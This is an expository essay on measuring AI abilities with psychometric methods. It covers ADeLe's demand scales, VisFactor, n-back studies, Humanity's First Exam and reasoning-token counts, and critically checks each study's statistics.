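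Asking what makes questions hard can change what a test seems to measure. Carroll looked at ten analogy questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which most people would describe as a test of reasoning. Even low scorers had a fair chance on the easiest ones, so they evidently understood what an analogy was. The hard questions had rarer words and, above all, subtler relations, as in "barren is to productivity as innocuous is to harm". He could be more exact about 15 vocabulary questions, because the frequency of the words in print predicted difficulty with a multiple correlation of 0.80. This explains 64 per cent of the variance, though the figure is rough because there were so few questions. He had no comparable scale for how complicated an analogy's rule is.

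### The complications Carroll admitted

Carroll thought the model should apply to any cognitive ability, but he had shown this only for simple cases. Speed and differing strategies were problems, and he pointed out that most tests also draw on more than one ability. He expected this to flatten the curves, because a task can then be hard for more than one reason, but he had not yet worked out the theory.

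School subjects raise another problem, because people learn different things. If one pupil has studied the French Revolution and another the Wars of the Roses, no single ranking of history questions by difficulty fits both.

Carroll also suggested investigating *g* by choosing tasks that share no ability except *g* and finding out which features make them hard, since those features should reveal something about what *g* is. He knew of nobody who had tried this. One practical obstacle to any study of this kind is that somebody has to rate many tasks on many features, but language models can now do the rating.

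### Eighteen scales of demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published their method in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, April 2026), a year after the first preprint. They wrote 18 rubrics. Each explains how to rate a question's demand on one dimension from 0 to 5 or more, and gives three sample questions for every level. ADeLe stands for "annotated demand levels".

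| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
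| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The extraneous demands make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is high for unusual questions, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes, so a model that gets each simple sum right 95 per cent of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

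For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues noticed that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ could answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They adopted this as a rule of thumb for every scale so that level 4 would mean the same thing in logic as in chemistry.

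Zhou and colleagues have not checked the rule against real success rates, and one of their examples contradicts it. In the Sally–Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest this could be level 4 for modelling other minds. By their rule, only one person in 1,000 should answer correctly, but most five-year-olds do. The levels are better read as ranking tasks within each scale than as a common unit across scales.

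GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks containing 63 tasks. It read each question with a rubric, reasoned step by step and gave a level. Each question received 18 ratings, for a total of almost 290,000, more than a team of psychologists could realistically produce by hand.

### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure a language model, an evaluator first runs it on all the questions. For each scale, the evaluator then groups the questions by level and drops any question that demands more on some other scale. A science question with level 3 for science and level 5 for logic, for example, does not count towards the science curve. The evaluator fits a curve to the success rates that remain:

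$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(x-A)}}$$

This is Carroll's formula with *c* set to zero, where *x* is the demand level and *k* is the steepness. *A* is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues calculate *A* as the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number. The 18 values of *A* form the model's ability profile.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. It answered 62 per cent of the questions on that curve correctly. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 question, its accuracy would drop below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. This stability is the main advantage of an ability over an ordinary benchmark score. Adding new models to the comparison doesn't change the ability either, whereas it can change a factor.

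The 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, illustrates how to use a profile. A system has four abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system should fail, because the question demands level 4 of its second ability, which is only 2. With an assumed steepness of 1.5, the curve for that ability gives

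$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5(4-2)}} \approx 0.05$$

Raising the second ability to 5 would increase this to 0.82, while raising the third from 4 to 5 would hardly change it. The profile suggests a cause but does not establish one, because Zhou and colleagues did not change one ability in a model and retest the model. They therefore go too far in calling this causal explanation.

The abilities are also less separate than they look in the profile. Suppose a model knows all of science but fails every question that needs level-4 logic, and half the level-4 science questions need it. Those questions stay on the science curve because no other demand exceeds level 4. The model's success rate on level-4 science questions drops to 50 per cent, so its knowledge of science appears to stop at level 4. A different mix of questions would change its measured ability. This is Carroll's problem of tasks with more than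 one source of difficulty, and the sorting rule only partly solves it.

Leaving out *c* causes a smaller error. Some multiple-choice questions in the battery have only four options, and guessing gets a quarter of these right on average. If a model's true midpoint on such questions is level 4 and the steepness is 1.5, its success rate falls to 50 per cent at about level 4.5. Carroll avoided this error in the pitch test by setting the threshold at 75 per cent.

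### A hierarchy without *g*, and no line back to Carroll

ADeLe's list comes from the fourteen abilities that Tolan and colleagues had used to compare machines with workers. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven that apply to text and divided some of them, which gave the 11 elemental scales. For example, logical and quantitative reasoning are two scales within one broad ability.

The resulting scales resemble the lower strata of CHC theory, but the reasons for separating abilities differ. CHC theory separates two abilities when people who do well on one do not reliably do well on the other, whereas ADeLe separates them when one can imagine many tasks that need a lot of one and little of the other, whether or not the two correlate in people or machines. Because ADeLe's design doesn't require abilities to correlate, it has no *g* at the top. It omits working memory and processing speed because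 Zhou and colleagues doubt that they are informative about machines. It has three scales for metacognition, although Carroll's hierarchy has no factor for monitoring one's own thinking.

The ADeLe criterion suits a field where the models being tested change every few months, and it lets researchers include an ability before any model has it. But it is very permissive, because one can imagine tasks that separate almost any two skills. As a partial check, Zhou and colleagues correlated the demand ratings across all questions. Most correlations were low or moderate, and only two exceeded 0.8, both of which involved forming concepts and abstractions.

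ADeLe's curves resemble Carroll's, but on the published record the two are separate uses of an older psychometric idea. The ADeLe preprint cites nothing by Carroll. For the curves it cites psychometric work from 1975 to 1983, including James Lumsden's "Person reliability" (1977), and for the 50 per cent point it cites a 1937 paper by Thurstone. Carroll credited Walker and Mosier. Kyllonen, a co-author of ADeLe who had recommended Carroll's broad abilities to the OECD, may well have known the 1987 chapter.

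### What the benchmarks demand

Carroll found that a test of analogies was partly a test of vocabulary. Researchers can use ADeLe to check many AI benchmarks for the same problem. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions' demand for that ability has a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the average demand for everything else is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific to what it claims to measure.

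| Benchmark | What its makers say it measures | Demands that meet the sensitivity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, forming concepts, attention, identifying relevant information |

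The Civil Service Examination and MedCalcBench results are reasons to interpret benchmark scores carefully. For example, a model could fail MedCalcBench because it overlooks a number in a long patient record, and its developer might wrongly conclude that it can't do the calculation.

The verdict on all 20 benchmarks depends on strict cut-offs, though. A set of questions that all demanded level 4 in logic would fail the sensitivity rule for lack of spread, although it would be a good test for strong models. Olympiad problems require picking out the relevant information, so OmniMath could hardly pass the specificity rule. The benchmarks' profiles are more informative than whether they pass or fail.

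Demand scales can also explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, 61.8 on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1 on GPQA and 13.3 on OlymMATH Hard, although all four benchmarks supposedly test reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning lay between 4.2 and 4.5. GSM8K typically demands levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities respectively, while OlymMATH Hard demands about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more knowledge of science, which would explain the model's slightly lower score on GPQA. People who disagree about whether language models can reason may be looking at questions with different levels of demand.

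### Fifteen language models

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models' accuracy on the whole battery ranged from 10 per cent for Babbage-002, a small, older model, to 84 per cent for OpenAI's o1.

A model's knowledge depended mainly on its size. Larger models had higher abilities on the knowledge scales, and distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger model's output, had lower ones. The gains from size were smaller among the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B has more than four times as many parameters as the 90-billion-parameter version, but its accuracy was only four percentage points higher, at 68 per cent.

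Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected. They also did better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, and this held even for a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues found the improvement in modelling other minds surprising, but caution that it rests on only about 300 questions. The reasoning models could also write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, compared with 2,000 for the others. Long answers are part of how such models work, so the comparison is fair for someone choosing between models, but it can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the higher token limit.

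### Predicting success on new questions

A good account of difficulty should predict which new questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand ratings and the guessing rating. They compared it with a predictor that used averaged word embeddings, which represent a question's words as numbers, and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B they trained on the full text of the questions.

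A predictor's score is how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The reported scores are averages across the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
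| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand ratings are as accurate as those from the trained Llama, but they need about four seconds of computing, compared with Llama's 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks they are more accurate than the other predictors, which have learned features of the old questions that no longer help. The probabilities predicted from the demand ratings are off by about 4 percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks.

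This is the best evidence for ADeLe, but it supports the ratings more than the ability profiles, because the predictor is trained on the ratings and the model's earlier successes and failures, not on the profiles. Zhou and colleagues also report in the preprint that six of the scales predict about as well as all 18, so the predictions provide little support for having that many.

The predictions were also weaker for reasoning models. On new benchmarks the score was 0.83 for GPT-4o, 0.71 for o1, and between 0.68 and 0.71 for the four distilled models. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of questions hard enough to make strong models fail. Since most leading models now reason before answering, 0.71 is probably a better guide than 0.83 to what a user could expect today.

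### Language models as raters

Everything in ADeLe depends on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, with three people on each, and discussed any large disagreements. The usual index of agreement compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that random ratings would have:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2_{\text{observed}}}{s^2_{\text{random}}}$$

Before discussion, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. Agreement above 0.7 conventionally counts as good.

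The convention is generous here. Random ratings over six levels have a variance of 2.92. If two raters differed by exactly one level on every question, the observed variance would be 0.5 and the index would be

$$1 - \frac{0.5}{2.92} \approx 0.83$$

So an average of 0.86 is only slightly better than being off by one level every time, on a scale where one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people succeed. The ratings are good enough to predict results across thousands of questions, but the rating of a single question is too imprecise to rely on heavily.

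GPT-4o also screened the questions for quality, graded the answers together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 models tested. It might have rated a question as hard because it would get that question wrong itself, which would make its own results easy to predict. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15, but this was also true for the predictors that did not use its ratings, so biased ratings are unlikely to be the main reason. The screening is a more likely reason, because Zhou and colleagues dropped about 12 per cent of the remaining questions when the two graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer, which removed some of its least clear-cut results.

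Replacing the rater is a better test. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human ratings almost as well (0.83) and predicted success about as well. Ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were worse on both measures. The scales therefore don't depend on one company's model, although they need a capable one.

It is harder to know whether any rater can judge the most difficult questions. The human raters admitted that some were beyond their expertise, so their agreement with GPT-4o is weakest as evidence for the hardest questions. The screening had the same weakness. A researcher checked 50 questions whose official answers GPT-4o had marked as surely wrong, and agreed with GPT-4o on 32 per cent, disagreed on 6 per cent and couldn't tell for the remaining 62 per cent. Some of the discarded questions may therefore have been sound but very hard.

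Newer models also need to be measured at the top of the scale. The *Nature* paper covers the same 15 models as the preprint, and the strongest, o1, dates from December 2024. Some abilities in the profiles already exceed 5, which is beyond nearly all the questions, because the curve-fitting assumes that every model's success falls to zero by level 20. If a model got 95 per cent right at every level, that assumption would largely determine its estimated ability.

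Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a further rubric that divides level 5 and above into levels 5 to 10. Old results would remain valid because a weak model would fail the new questions. But the rule of thumb behind the levels implies that one person in a billion could answer a level 10 question, and no sample of people could confirm that. A problem that no human has solved would have no level. Extending the scale that far would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how many people succeed, such as hertz in Carroll's pitch test.

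## Elementary tasks for machines

ADeLe's scales become unreliable at the top, where hardly anyone can judge the questions. At the bottom, models can fail questions that are easy for people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that models from several companies failed a question about how many mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. Easy questions have had less attention than hard ones because people expect a model that can do research mathematics to be able to count objects in a picture.

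Carroll defined an elementary cognitive task (ECT) as one that has a specified outcome, requires few mental operations and depends on instructions. Each part of this definition is harder to apply to machines than to people.

### What counts as correct

In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted 20 visual tests from the 1976 successor to the 1963 kit into VisFactor, a benchmark for language models that accept images. Someone who guessed would get about 22 per cent of the original questions right. They therefore split many questions into several yes-or-no judgements and gave credit only when all of them were correct, which reduced the expected score from guessing to 2.9 per cent.

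Each item in Card Rotations consists of eight judgements about whether a drawing shows the same shape rotated or its mirror image, and the item counts as correct only if all eight are right. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, got 88 per cent of the single judgements right but only half of the items.

Yuan and colleagues overlook this effect when they interpret another test, Identical Pictures. Most models score between 30 and 60 per cent on it, although one would expect a person either to do it almost perfectly or to be at chance. They take the middling scores as evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning. But each item combines five judgements, and a model that gets 80 or 90 per cent of single judgements right, with independent errors, would score

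$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Ordinary unreliability is enough to explain the result.

University students took a sample of the items under the same rules, so the comparison with people is fair.

| Test | What it requires | Students | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed Words | Read a word with parts of its letters missing | 77% | 6% |
| Identical Pictures | Decide which pictures match a given one | 92% | 40% |
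| Card Rotations | Tell a turned shape from its mirror image | 83% | 50% |
| Map Planning | Find the shortest route on a map | 97% | 88% |
| Picture-Number | Recall the number paired with a picture | 100% | 100% |
| Diagramming Relationships | Choose a diagram of how classes of things overlap | 52% | 97% |
| Average of all 20 tests | | 79% | 56% |

Scores stayed near 25 per cent through most of 2025, then rose to 46 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Pro late that year and 56 per cent with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 83 per cent on 45 text-only tests from the kit, so its difficulty was mainly with images.

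Some low scores, however, have little to do with visual perception. On three of the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer to a statement and its negation more than 84 per cent of the time. Its overall score of 17 per cent therefore partly reflects a tendency to repeat one answer, and is a weaker measure of the model's visual perception than it seems.

### Few operations for whom?

Carroll counted the operations that a person needs to do a task. If a person needs two or three, there is no reason to expect a language model to need a similar number. A model passes every token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use all the earlier text at once. The model can also write out intermediate steps, which gives it more passes through the stack.

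In the Copying Test, people see a path of straight lines and work out where it would end on a grid of dots. Students told Yuan and colleagues that they judged the end point directly from the start. The models traced the path in words, one segment at a time, and could make a mistake on any of them. GPT-4o solved every problem when it received the lines as coordinates in text, but only 6 per cent when it had to read them from the image, a step that people hardly notice.

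*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. In the memory tests, models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for people. The digits stay in the model's input, so it only has to copy them. But when the task was to repeat three digits in reverse order, models were correct 61 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for people.

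A model can also get a high score by using a different method from people. GPT-4.1 scored 93 per cent on the Picture-Number test even with 80 pairs, but when Yuan and colleagues replaced the pictures of familiar objects with abstract line patterns, its score fell to 33 per cent. The model seems to have relied on naming the pictures. The test measures associative memory in people, but a developer who interpreted the model's original score that way would wrongly expect it to remember the patterns too.

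### Instructions and the n-back task

In the *n*-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. People get worse as *n* grows. In an earlier study, researchers found the same decline in GPT-3.5 and interpreted it as a memory limit of about three items.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were doing a different task from the one they were given, so they asked each model to name the earlier letter as well as judge whether it matched the current one. Given 2-back instructions and a worked example, Qwen 1.5 14B retrieved the right letter only 9 per cent of the time, and its answers mostly fitted the 1-back task. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but drifted towards 1-back as its errors accumulated. Llama 3.1 70B retrieved 99 per cent of the letters at 2-back,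 and 72 per cent at 10-back after examples of increasing difficulty. A memory score for the Qwen model would be meaningless, just as it would be meaningless to time the reasoning steps of Luria's villager, who was not attempting the deduction.

Misunderstanding the instructions does not fully explain why models do poorly on *n*-back tasks. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models and found that the instructed rule best fitted the model's answers in 76 of 90 cases. Performance still fell as *n* grew. Most false matches were on lures, letters that had appeared one place too early or too late to count as matches. At 2-back, the typical model accepted 79 per cent of lures but only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

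Gong then looked for the operation that failed. When a model missed a true match, the parts of it that contributed most to its performance had usually attended to the correct earlier letter. A simple classifier given the model's internal activity could also tell matches from lures almost perfectly, though the model's own answers barely distinguished them. Sharpening attention hardly helped, but weakening the internal traces of the competing letters improved sensitivity to true matches in 42 of 43 combinations of model and task. With this change, the largest model did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back.

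The models found the right letter, but the other letters interfered with the decision. Gong could disrupt one operation and measure the change in score, which is a large advantage over Carroll, who had to infer operations from instructions and response times. However, the models in this experiment are much smaller and older than today's best.

The pattern of errors depends on how researchers give the test. Hou and colleagues found that models accepted 33 per cent of ordinary non-matching letters as matches at 2-back, compared with 7 per cent for people. Gong had given the models three solved sequences, shown them the correct answers to earlier letters, and adjusted the threshold for saying "match", while Hou and colleagues used the models' answers without adjustment. The two studies also tested different models, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap between their results,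 and their error rates are not directly comparable.

A more basic objection is that the letters stay in the model's input throughout the test. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that n-back and digit-span tests therefore test how a model uses its context window. A test of working memory would require the model to retain information that is not in the text, such as a number it has chosen but not written down. "Working memory" is therefore the wrong label for what these tests measure, but the n-back results are still useful evidence about how well a model retrieves one item from among similar ones, which working with long documents also requires.

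### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. One family is about the colours of letters in a neon sign, and others involve counting objects, following arrows or sorting lists. Four people answered each original question without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the originals that at least three people got right.

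These questions are easy, but they are not ECTs in Carroll's sense. The median person needed about a minute, which is long enough for dozens of mental operations, whereas matching two letters takes roughly half a second.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers picked at random are all correct is

$$\frac{c(c-1)(c-2)(c-3)}{6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3}$$

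The score for a family is the product of this figure across its four questions. A model that gets one of a family's 24 answers wrong is right 96 per cent of the time, but its consistency score is 33 per cent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 204 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 274 |
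| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 9,852 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 382 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 6,616 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 2,951 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 3,094 |

The best five models average 86 per cent on the strict measure. If their errors were scattered at random, 97 per cent accuracy would give a strict score of 0.97¹⁶, or about 61 per cent. They score higher because they tend to fail the same questions repeatedly.

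Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly every model gets at least one of the 16 answers in a family right. That is a very low bar. The 16 answers cover four questions, so a model could get one question wrong every time and still pass. About half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, which looks more like an inability than a lapse.

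The exam is good evidence that models make mistakes on simple questions, but it does not show that people are more consistent. People got 91 per cent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models. Nobody asked them to answer four variants of each question four times each. If their mistakes were random, they would get all 16 answers right only about 22 per cent of the time. The selection of questions also favours people, because at least one AI model had to get each question wrong during development.

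Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, although only 58 per cent of the questions had images. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. An AI judge assigned the causes, and a second one agreed in 84 per cent of cases. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. More reasoning can't recover a visual detail that the model missed, and when Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency fell by only 3 percentage points on visual tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

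### A floor and a ceiling

Most benchmarks look for the hardest task a model can do. Carroll's curve describes this ceiling well, but it assumes that success approaches 100 per cent as tasks get easier. Representing a model that slips on easy tasks requires one more parameter:

$$p = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-1.7a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *c* is again the chance of guessing correctly, and *d* is the success rate on tasks far below the model's ability, *θ*. Raising *θ* lets the model do harder tasks without changing *d*.

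Small differences in *d* matter in long jobs. Suppose a report requires 20 readings from charts and one error spoils it. A model that gets 97 per cent of readings right completes 54 per cent of reports correctly, while one that gets 99 per cent right completes 82 per cent. A buyer who wants to automate such reports should care more about those two percentage points than about a better score on olympiad problems.

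*Humanity's First Exam* does not measure *d* cleanly, because a question that is easy for people can be hard for a model. Across types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always solved, and did well on counting objects, which was hard for the models. To estimate *d*, researchers would need tasks that are easy for the model. They would find these by varying features such as the number of objects or how much they overlap.

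### What could stand in for reaction time

Psychologists found reaction time useful because people make few errors on ECTs. A model's clock time depends on the hardware, so Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues at MIT instead counted reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, both within and between types. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles with coloured grids took the most of both. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the correlations as 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the type of problem.

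Part of such a match can come from the length of the question. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), human response times correlated 0.67 with item length. If a model's token counts correlated 0.60 with length, length alone would produce a correlation of

$$0.67 \times 0.60 \approx 0.40$$

The relationship remained strong for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B, after the researchers removed the effect of length. But it does not extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general correspondence between tokens and human times.

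Even a close match is weak evidence of how the model works. Adding numbers column by column takes more steps when they have more digits, whether a person or a model does it. The correlation shows that the same problems take more work for both, but different procedures can produce the same order of difficulty. Similarly, different procedures could have produced the straight line in Sternberg's memory-scanning data.

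Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that models use more tokens when they get a problem wrong than when they get the same problem right, while people spend less time on their errors. A long response from a model may therefore indicate an error. This may not hold for images, since *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found no clear relation between reasoning length and accuracy on perception tests.

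Token counts also can't be used to compare models the way Jensen used reaction times to compare people. GPT-6.2 Astra used 204 reasoning tokens per question in *Humanity's First Exam*, and Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852 for a slightly lower score. The companies count tokens differently, and none of the counts includes the computation inside the layers. At its low setting, Astra used 14 tokens on average and was still right 95 per cent of the time. Token counts can rank problems for a single model, as in *GIM* (2026), which found that they rise roughly exponentially with difficulty. Accuracy under controlled changes in difficulty is a better measure for comparing models on simple tasks.

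### From simple tasks to complex ones

The hope behind ECTs was that a few well-understood operations would explain performance on complicated tests, which they have done only partly in people.

The most encouraging figures for machines come from VisFactor. Its scores correlated 0.93 with VisualPuzzles and 0.81 with MMMU-Pro, a broad benchmark of questions with images, but −0.49 with MathVista, which tests mathematics in visual contexts. Yuan and colleagues count the negative correlation as a success because it shows that VisFactor measures something different. The result is odd, though, since reading a diagram should help with mathematics about diagrams. Some of the samples were small, so none of these correlations is strong evidence.

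Model size could produce a good part of any such link. In Hou and colleagues' study, the main component of the simple tasks correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. For the comprehension factor in the 2023 study, the figure was 0.70. If those figures held for the same models, size alone would make simple and complex performance correlate

$$0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56$$

A useful simple task has to predict more than one could from knowing how big the model is.

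Hou and colleagues tried a stricter test of this sort, though only among the simple tasks. They predicted each task's score in model families that they had left out of the analysis. Adding scores from tasks in the same human category, such as working memory, reduced the error by 3 per cent, with an uncertainty range from −6 to 6. About one in seven random groupings did at least as well. In simulations, the test usually detected groupings as strong as those in people, so the null result is some evidence against groupings that strong in the models. In VisFactor, by contrast, tests of the same human factor still correlated at 0.23 after Yuan and colleagues removed each model's average score. Human categories may fit models' scores better on visual tests than on the mixture of tasks that Hou and colleagues used.

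The strongest evidence against a general link is that the best models fail some elementary tasks but can do advanced mathematics. Kelly and colleagues contrast models' errors on their exam with a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Counting partly hidden objects evidently isn't a prerequisite for advanced mathematics in text, but being unable to count them could still limit a robot or an agent that works from screenshots. Researchers should therefore look for links between tasks that share an operation.

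Correlations between existing models are unlikely to settle even this narrower question. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 beyond the effects of size and date would take about 85 unrelated models, and Hou and colleagues had only 23 families. Training experiments need fewer models. Researchers could train ten copies of one open-weight model to read positions in images, using VisFactor's generator, which can produce unlimited problems for twelve of its tests. Ten other copies would get the same amount of training on a different simple task, such as reversing lists. The researchers would then test all the copies on new complex tasks, some requiring 5 or 20 position readings and others none.

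If errors in reading positions hold the model back, and it can't correct them later, the expected gain follows from the number of readings *m*. Training that raises accuracy per reading from 97 to 99 per cent should multiply success on the whole task by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.97}\right)^m$$

That is a relative gain of 11 per cent on tasks with 5 readings, 50 per cent on tasks with 20, and none on tasks without images. The experiment should cover several model families, and the researchers should publish their predictions beforehand. Gains of the same size on every task would suggest that the training had improved something general. If the copies learned to read positions but did no better on the complex tasks than the copies trained on lists, position reading would not explain the complex scores, however strongly the two correlate across models.
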